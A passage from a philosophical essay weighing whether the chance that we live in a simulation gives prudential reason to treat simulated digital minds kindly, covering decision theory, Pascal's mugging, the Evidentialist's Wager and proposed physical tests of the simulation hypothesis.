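| Hard lives, then compensation | 44.4% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Disregard | 44.4% | 11.1% | 12.5% |

Before we consider what our world is like, abstaining is evidence that nobody is simulating us, while building kind worlds is evidence that somebody is simulating us and treats us well. Once we take our world into account, the two policies are equally good evidence, because simulators who run only good lives can't be ours. If compensation would be worth 100 to us, choosing good lives gains only 1.8 over disregard, while choosing compensation gains 12.5. A purely self-interested evidential reasoner would therefore make her simulated people suffer and compensate them later, even if giving them good lives took fewer resources.

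The advice differs in the other versions of the argument. If simulators watch us and reward kindness, they would have most reason to reward people who give simulated minds good lives. They might also reward people who choose not to create simulations, but they would have no act of kindness to observe. Abstaining does avoid the risk, which worried Greene, that building simulations would end our own world. In the version based on cooperation between levels, abstaining contributes nothing, because the people who would have received the help never exist.

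### Copying, pausing and deleting

It is hard to define a good life for a mind that a simulator can copy, pause or delete. Shulman and Bostrom note that a computer can immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy of a newer edition, whereas a human replacement starts as a baby. Firms would have a commercial reason to do this often, so there might be huge numbers of minds that start as adults and exist for an afternoon. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived much longer, each of these minds has a strong claim to more time or to compensation.

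It is less clear that deleting one of two identical copies kills anybody. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Pain is simpler. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so having a spare copy doesn't make it acceptable to hurt the first. (They put these propositions forward very tentatively. In a discussion on LessWrong, under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, one of the two called the document "the wreckage of an abandoned book project".)

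Pausing a mind does little harm if it later resumes, much as a person survives a coma, but leaving it running unattended may be far worse. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than we do, and their welfare depends on time as they experience it. If a laboratory leaves a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain in distress for ten hours overnight, the mind experiences more than a year of suffering.

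Simulators can't escape these duties by designing minds that agree to anything. Bostrom and Shulman think people should create minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but should try to avoid creating miserable minds that approve anyway. They warn that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. By their standard, digital minds should spend nearly all their time above the point where life is neither good nor bad, and none of it far below.

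One of their cheaper proposals, for today's most advanced AI systems, is to save a mind's full state when its program ends, so that someone can later revive it and improve its life. They suggest spending about 0.1% of the budget on this, or $1,000 for a simulation that costs $1 million. Saving minds has an advantage for the evidential argument because we can't observe whether our simulators save people who die, whereas the hardships of our world are evidence that they don't spare people pain. A civilisation that gives its simulated people good lives and saves them when they die would therefore get some evidence that its own dead are stored somewhere, without making anyone suffer first.

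### Enormous rewards and tiny probabilities

By the earlier rough estimate, our kindness raises the chance that any simulators we have are kind by 3.3 percentage points. If there is a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, giving up 5 buys a 1% chance of gaining 1,000, which is a better bargain than most insurance. But suppose there is only a 0.01% chance that our simulators would decide by this argument. Our kindness then raises the chance that they are kind by only a third of 0.01%. Multiplied by the 30% chance that we have simulators, that leaves a 0.001% chance of gaining anything. The gain from kind simulators would then have to be 5/0.00001 = 500,000 to justify the same sacrifice, and the argument begins to resemble Pascal's wager.

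Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. The causal version of the argument for kindness has the same form if simulators might offer an endless afterlife. It is easier to act on, since people can choose to be kind but can't choose to believe, but it otherwise has the same faults. Tossing a coin to decide whether to be kind would also have an infinite expected value, and so would cruelty, if there is any chance that simulators reward that instead.

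Large finite rewards cause problems too. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his money and promises to return far more. Pascal thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a smaller one, so the mugger claims magic powers and offers a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. In another version, the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that a policy of ignoring threats solves that version but not the one with a promised reward. The argument for kindness also concerns a reward, though one that nobody has promised.

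Robin Hanson suggested a reply to the mugger, and *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) develops it. If a universe contains a vast number of people, very few of them can control what happens to all the others. So the probability that you can help N people should fall roughly in proportion as N grows, and the expected benefit stays finite however large a number the mugger names.

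A similar limit applies to rewards from simulators, because a long afterlife uses computing power. Suppose simulators have enough to run an average of 100 extra years for each person they simulate. They could give 100 years to everyone, or a million years to one person in 10,000. Either way, someone who doesn't know whether she will be chosen has an expected reward of 100 years. This limit holds only if we have some idea of how much computing power simulators have. If their physics is nothing like ours, we can't rule out that they have enough for the problem to return.

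In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas explain why it is hard to find a satisfactory rule for such cases. On a "reckless" theory, however good a certain outcome is, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better. On a "timid" theory, it can be right to pass up an enormous possible gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Both conclusions seem wrong. Someone who can't choose between the theories can still accept the argument for kindness when the chance is around 1%, but she should distrust any version that relies on larger rewards to make up for smaller probabilities.

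### The Evidentialist's Wager

A small credence in a decision theory can also determine a large decision. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain medicine. The first box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second holds ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the second box saves 8.8 more lives on average than taking both under evidential decision theory, while taking both saves one more life under causal decision theory.

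If you have 1% credence in evidential theory and 99% in causal theory, and you weight the stakes by those credences, taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking two scores 0.99, so you take both. But many other people, now or in the future, may face similar problems and reason much as you do. If your taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point, each person adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes, before weighting, and nothing to the causal stakes. With 1,025 such people, the evidential stakes reach 99 lives, and 1% of that is 0.99, which equals the score for taking both boxes.

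The wager depends on several conditions:

- It must be rational to hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which taking both boxes gains you a stick of gum and taking one is evidence that you will save a million lives. Even people who favour causal theory may feel that they should take one. But someone who is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about how to hedge between them, and about how to handle that uncertainty in turn. They call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.
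- Both theories must measure outcomes on the same scale. They defend this on the grounds that a decision theory doesn't determine what you value.
- People who tend to choose as you do must outnumber those who tend to do the opposite.
- You must be an altruist, so that you care about the lives those other people save.

The last condition fails when you want your own simulators to treat you well. A thousand other civilisations may become kinder if you are kind, but only one of them could be simulating you. In the running example, the evidential benefit can't exceed 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, even if your simulators are certain to choose as you do. With 1% credence in evidential theory, that counts for 3, less than the 5 you would give up. With the rough estimate of 3.3 percentage points, the benefit is 10, and you would need more than 50% credence. An infinite universe would contain unlimited numbers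 of people who reason as you do, but it wouldn't raise the limit of 300.

Impartial altruists have little use for the wager here. If kindness gives the simulated minds 1,000 units of value and takes 5 from the simulator, causal theory already recommends it. If it gave them only 3, both theories would recommend against it, because every civilisation that chose alike would also give up 5 to provide 3.

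The wager could matter to someone with narrower sympathies, who cares about human beings everywhere, including simulated ones, but not about the octopus-like minds on her own computers. Under causal theory, she has no reason to be kind to those minds. But suppose she values good treatment of simulated humans at 1,000 per civilisation, and her kindness is evidence that other civilisations are each one percentage point more likely to provide it. At 1% credence in evidential theory, each civilisation then adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.1 to the expected value of her kindness, so more than 50 civilisations would justify giving up 5 to be kind.

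### Short-lived simulations

Tomasik's main argument concerns altruists who think that nearly all the value of their actions lies in effects over billions of years. He expects most simulations to be short, since simulators can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. If we are in a short one, work for the distant future achieves nothing, but helping people and animals alive today still does good. And if many copies of us in different simulations choose alike, each good deed happens many times over.

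He estimates the value of far-future work relative to short-term help as roughly T × D / F:

- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, because digital minds may feel more intensely and be easier to help. He puts it at 10,000.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future, and he puts it at 1/1,000.
- F is the share of advanced civilisations' computing, measured by the experience it contains, that goes into simulating planets at about our stage. He puts it at one in a million.

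The result is 10 million, so far-future work still comes out ahead. But without simulations, his figures would give at least 10^31, since the future may contain 10^30 times as much experience as the present. He stresses that the argument matters even if the simulation hypothesis has only a 1% or 0.01% chance of being correct.

This weakens the case for kindness to simulated minds that requires sacrifice, because most of what anyone can do for them today would help minds that don't exist yet. One of Tomasik's examples of far-future work is spreading the idea that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems. If our world is about to end, that effort is wasted. Kindness to any digital minds that already have experiences keeps its value because it helps them in the short term.

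The prudential argument is also weaker because civilisations that last long enough to run simulations are less likely to be simulated than we are. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated civilisations like ours for each one at the base level, but only one simulated civilisation in 10,000 lasts until it can simulate minds. We would be 99.9% likely to have simulators today. A civilisation that could simulate minds would put its own chance at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, assuming that base-level civilisations survive. On the rough estimate of 3.3 points, kindness would be worth about 3 to that civilisation, which is less than 5.

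Tomasik also worries that helping can backfire by saving our simulators computing power. If we reduced the number of wild animals to prevent their suffering, simulators might use the saved power to run more worlds like ours. The same could happen if we chose not to simulate minds, though simulators who already had all the worlds they needed might use that power for something else.

### What the argument adds to moral reasons

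These calculations leave out the simulated minds' own interests. Suppose kindness improves their lives by 1,000, as much as kind simulators would improve ours. A simulator who cares about them only a hundredth as much as she cares about herself has a moral reason worth 10, more than the 5 she gives up. The rough estimate put the prudential reason at 10 too, but that figure depends on a disputed decision theory and a guess about unknown simulators.

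The moral reason also grows with the number of minds. If she runs 100 worlds, kindness to all of them takes 500 from her, and her moral reason is worth 1,000. Her prudential reason still can't exceed 300, because she has at most one set of simulators. The prudential reason is therefore too weak to justify kindness when she has the most people in her power.

A more ordinary prudential reason for kindness applies even if we have no simulators. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that advanced digital minds, in our future or in other civilisations, may judge us by how we treated their precursors. If such minds ever have power over us, their opinion could matter a great deal.

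The argument from simulators might still persuade someone who gives simulated minds no moral weight, but it could also lead her to treat them badly. She might give them hard lives for the sake of the evidence, or stop being kind altogether if she became convinced that she was not simulated herself. She would also care most about minds whose situation resembles her own, since how she treats those is the best evidence of how her simulators treat her. Her treatment of a copied office assistant that exists for an afternoon would be weak evidence of this, so she would have little reason to treat it well.

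## Why the argument is hard to test

The case for kindness to simulated minds draws on four claims: that we may live in a simulation, that our simulators care how we treat the minds we simulate, that their decisions are correlated with ours, and that a correlation can be a reason to act. Physicists have proposed experiments that bear on whether we live in a simulation. The other three claims are harder to test, and no experiment could settle the fourth.

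### A grid in the cosmic rays

The best-known proposal for a test comes from Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force in volumes a few femtometres across (a proton is a little under two femtometres wide) by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. Beane and colleagues supposed that someone simulates our whole universe in the same way, and asked what its inhabitants might notice.

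On a cubic grid, moving along the edges of the cubes is different from moving along a diagonal. Low-energy particles would hardly show the difference, but particles whose wavelength is close to the grid spacing would. The grid also sets a maximum energy, which is higher for a finer grid. The most energetic particles we know of are cosmic rays, and very few arrive with energies above a limit that *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts at around 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. Ordinary physics already explains this limit, because the fastest protons lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the Big Bang.

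Beane and colleagues used the energies of the cosmic rays that do reach us to calculate that the points of any such grid can be at most about 10^-12 femtometres apart. If the spacing is close to that limit, the arrival directions of the most energetic rays should show the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much finer, the collisions remove the rays that would have revealed the grid.

The test assumes a uniform cubic grid and the simplest known method of putting particles on it, which might suit an early simulation. But physicists already use better methods that hide most traces of the grid, and the paper says that probably only "the very earliest" simulations of universes would do without them. Bostrom adds that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power. He expects simulators to use something more like generative AI to produce plausible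 impressions for the people inside.

Finding no trace of a simulation would therefore barely change the probability that we live in one. Suppose we start at 50%, and 1% of simulations would leave a trace that our instruments could find. If we look and find none, the probability falls to 0.495/0.995, or 49.7%.

Finding that space has a grid would be a major discovery, but it wouldn't prove that we live in a simulation, because space at the base level might have a grid too. At a public debate in 2016, reported on the website Hippo Reads, Chalmers argued that physics might show that our universe is computational without showing that anyone created it on purpose. Greene, however, thinks an anomaly would prove that we live in a simulation, because it would be either a real trace of one or an illusion planted by the simulators. He overlooks the possibility that a grid could be natural.

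### Kipping's even odds

At the end of the debate, the physicists Lisa Randall, James Gates and Max Tegmark put the chance that we live in a simulation at 0%, 1% and 17%, respectively. Chalmers said 42%, as a joke about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Kipping (2020) tried to calculate the probability instead, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*.

He compares two hypotheses and gives them even odds. On one, nobody ever simulates conscious beings, so we certainly live at the base level. On the other, a base civilisation starts a chain that eventually contains N simulated worlds, and our chance of living in one of them is N/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

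P(we live in a simulation) = 1/2 × N/(N + 1)

which is 25% for one simulated world, 49.95% for a thousand, and never quite 50%. Kipping concludes that a half is the most generous probability anyone can assign.

But that ceiling is just the even odds Kipping started with. Someone who began with a 10% credence that civilisations run simulations would get a ceiling of 10%. Kipping's first hypothesis also merges two of Bostrom's three propositions, so someone who gave each of the three an equal share would get a ceiling of a third. Kipping says that even odds may be too generous to simulations, because the simulation hypothesis is more complicated. The self-indication assumption, however, would push the answer close to 100% if there were many simulated worlds, as it did in the earlier example.

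Kipping agrees with Bostrom that if we started running simulations with conscious inhabitants, we would very probably be living in one ourselves. But we could draw that conclusion only if we knew the inhabitants were conscious, and we have no instrument that detects consciousness.

### Can physics rule out a simulation?

Some recent papers claim to refute the simulation hypothesis. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) calculated that simulators would have to convert all the stars in a typical globular cluster into energy to store a description of the Earth in the finest detail that physics allows.

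He then considered a less detailed simulation of Earth, just fine enough to match what our instruments detect. Neutrinos from other galaxies pass through the planet before reaching a detector at the South Pole, so he assumes that the simulators must simulate the interior in enough detail to model their passage. Storing this version of Earth would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But even with a black hole as the computer, simulating one second would take geological ages.

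Bostrom answers that simulators only have to make the world look real to the people inside it. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. A related blog post, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, develops this answer. Simulators need not compute a planet if they can compute what a satellite will record of it, and they could produce the flash in the neutrino detector without sending anything through the Earth. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* also proposes a simulation that saves computing power by depending on observers.

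Vazza considers this possibility near the end of his paper. He says that once many people share a consistent world and do experiments in it, simulators will need a detailed model of the planet after all. His refutation depends on this claim, but he gives no calculation to support it.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes the bolder claim that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible. It holds that a complete account of physical reality includes truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could reproduce that reality. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that limits on what we can prove do not restrict what the universe can compute. To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that, to get from one moment to the next, nature solves a problem no computer can solve, and nobody has found a process that does. This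 reply seems right, because a computer can run a program step by step even if nobody can prove whether the program will ever stop.

These arguments concern only what computers can do, so we can't infer from them what simulators would want. Beane and colleagues suggest in passing that simulators might be physicists exploring the roughly 10^500 versions of physics that string theory may allow. Such simulators would be interested in our particle masses and would have no obvious reason to reward kindness.

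Vazza's calculations bear on how closely any simulators would resemble us. He varied six physical constants at random and found combinations that would let a universe simulate our Earth, but their values differed from ours by many orders of magnitude. If he is right, any simulators we have live under very different physics, so they are less likely to have decided how to treat simulated minds for reasons like ours.

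### Looking for rewards

If we live in a simulation, we could test whether our simulators reward kindness by being kind and seeing whether things go well for us, but we might learn little from the result. Say we think there is a 20% chance that they reward kindness during our history, by raising the probability of a good century from 50% to 60%. If we are kind and then have a good century, our estimate rises only to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 23%. If we have a bad century, it falls to about 17%. If the reward comes only after death or after the simulation ends, it doesn't affect how the century goes, so our estimate stays at 20% either way.

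Even if we treated simulated minds kindly and then prospered for centuries, our prosperity could have other explanations. Patience and cooperation may make a society both kinder and more prosperous. Our simulators might also be generous to everyone, kind or not. And we have no way to compare our history with that of a similar civilisation that was cruel to its simulated minds.

Within our own civilisation, a thousand laboratories could each toss a coin to decide whether to give their simulated minds pleasant lives, then compare how they had fared ten years later. The coin toss would keep differences in patience and cooperation from biasing the results, though customers might still prefer the kinder laboratories. But the experiment could detect only rewards that went to particular laboratories within ten years. Simulators who can read minds might also not reward a laboratory for kindness decided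 by a coin toss, since they would know it showed little about the laboratory's character.

*Don't Fear The Simulators*, a Slate Star Codex post about physical tests, points out that simulators who monitor us closely would know about any test in advance and could fake the results. If they openly announced what they reward, that would be clearer evidence, but they could announce one rule and follow another.

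### Looking for a correlation

To measure how often simulators and the people they simulate make the same choice, we would need to observe many pairs, but we have never observed a simulator. Bostrom writes that it is unclear how we could estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about why people run simulations.

If we became simulators ourselves, we could at least study the levels of simulation below ours. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) proposes simulating a universe and watching whether intelligent life appears there and wants to simulate a universe of its own. According to the paper, seeing life appear would not settle whether we live in a simulation. We could extend the experiment by treating half of 1,000 simulated civilisations kindly and half harshly, then recording how each one treats the minds it simulates.

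The experiment would be cruel, and it would mostly measure how upbringing affects kindness. The evidential argument depends on whether simulators and simulated people reason alike, but we would be the only simulators in the experiment. Running it would also weaken the argument it was meant to test because, as noted earlier, simulators who have watched many civilisations decide learn almost nothing more from their own choice.

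### Why no experiment can settle the decision theory

Whether a correlation gives us a reason to act is a question about what we ought to do, which makes it hard to test by experiment. If organisers offered Newcomb's two boxes to a thousand people, with real money and a predictor as reliable as the one in the thought experiment, people who took one box would go home far richer on average than people who took both. But the organisers could then open the remaining boxes and show everyone who took only one that they had left $1,000 behind.

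Evidential theorists would point to the averages and causal theorists to the $1,000. But both sides would have predicted both results, so neither would have a reason to change its mind. The same would happen if we had records of a million simulated civilisations and the kind ones nearly always had kind simulators. A causal theorist could accept every record and still say that each kind civilisation's sacrifice did nothing to improve its own treatment.

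Philosophers test decision theories against intuitions about particular cases. In one case, Death has predicted which of two cities you will go to and is waiting for you there. Greene reports that Arif Ahmed objects to one form of causal decision theory because it advises against choosing at random, even though half the people who chose that way would survive. Such cases can make a theory look less attractive, but they aren't observations that could prove it false.

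### Could testing be dangerous?

Greene's warning about building simulations, described earlier through the case of Margaret, rests partly on how programmers work today. They usually terminate runaway programs, such as endlessly nested simulations, because that is simpler and safer than modifying them as they run.

Modification could also ruin a simulation's value for research. To study what caused the First World War, historians might run a vast number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. If they altered the inhabitants' psychology so that nobody wanted to build simulations, they might no longer learn much about real history from the results.

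He extends the warning to experiments like the search for a grid. If we discovered that we live in a simulation, our history would diverge from that of any unsimulated civilisation. This would make our world useless to most historians, except those studying how people react to such a discovery, and the simulators might shut it down. Greene compares the search to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A click is only weak evidence that it isn't, and a shot comes too late to be useful. (Philosophical arguments are safe, because people at the base level would think of them too.)

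He suggests that scientists would need extreme benefits to justify a collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of causing a giant implosion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we live in a simulation, a 1% chance that it contains a trace we could find, and a 10% chance that finding it would lead the simulators to end our world. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.03%, thirty times that of the collider experiment.

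Slate Star Codex offers two replies. First, simulators who would immediately notice our discovery would also have noticed our plans for the experiment, which the New York Times had discussed, and could have fixed the flaw beforehand. Second, they have probably run many other civilisations that thought of the same experiment, so they should know how to handle it. Greene might answer that interference spoils the simulation's data, but faking a reading to match what physicists at the base level would see would keep our history closer to theirs.

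The remaining danger comes from simulators who are not watching closely but have set their computer to stop automatically if something goes wrong. One reader of the post had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them. He doubted that an automatic check would cover anything as obscure as our physics experiments. The risk from searching therefore seems much lower than 0.03%, though the benefit is small too. Bostrom agrees with Greene that we should probably not run a test that would give a clear answer, but he doubts that we could design one.

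The blog post treats the computing power used by our own simulations as a more serious risk, though it predicts that superintelligent machines will be able to advise us by then. This risk matters more for the argument because we have to run simulations before we can be kind to anyone in them.

### What one civilisation can show

We may still gather indirect evidence without a special experiment. Bostrom points out that if our civilisation came close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, we would have less reason to think that most civilisations die out early and more reason to think that we live in a simulation.

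The evidence most relevant to the argument about kindness would be how we come to treat the minds we make. In a 2007 interview quoted by Hippo Reads, Bostrom said that simulating the Holocaust with conscious people would seem as atrocious as the original. He hoped that any of our descendants who built simulations would "be kind to their critters". This is mildly encouraging from a leading writer on simulations, but he didn't have to give anything up to say it.

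How people treat simulated minds may be hard to interpret. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a simulation of a mind is no more a mind than a simulated storm is wet. A civilisation that agreed might delete millions of simulated people without being cruel by its own standards. Another might treat them well only because customers or the law demanded it. The most informative cases would be those in which people believed the minds were conscious, could be kind only by making a real sacrifice, and recorded their reasons.

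Even a perfect record would cover only one civilisation. If we start by treating every possible share of kind civilisations as equally likely, then learn that ours is kind, we can be 95% confident only that the true share is between 16% and 99%. If ours were unkind, the range would be 1% to 84%. Counting each laboratory or country separately would not narrow the range much, because they belong to one species and influence one another. If about half of all civilisations are kind, we would need to observe nearly 400 independent ones to get a range ten percentage points wide.
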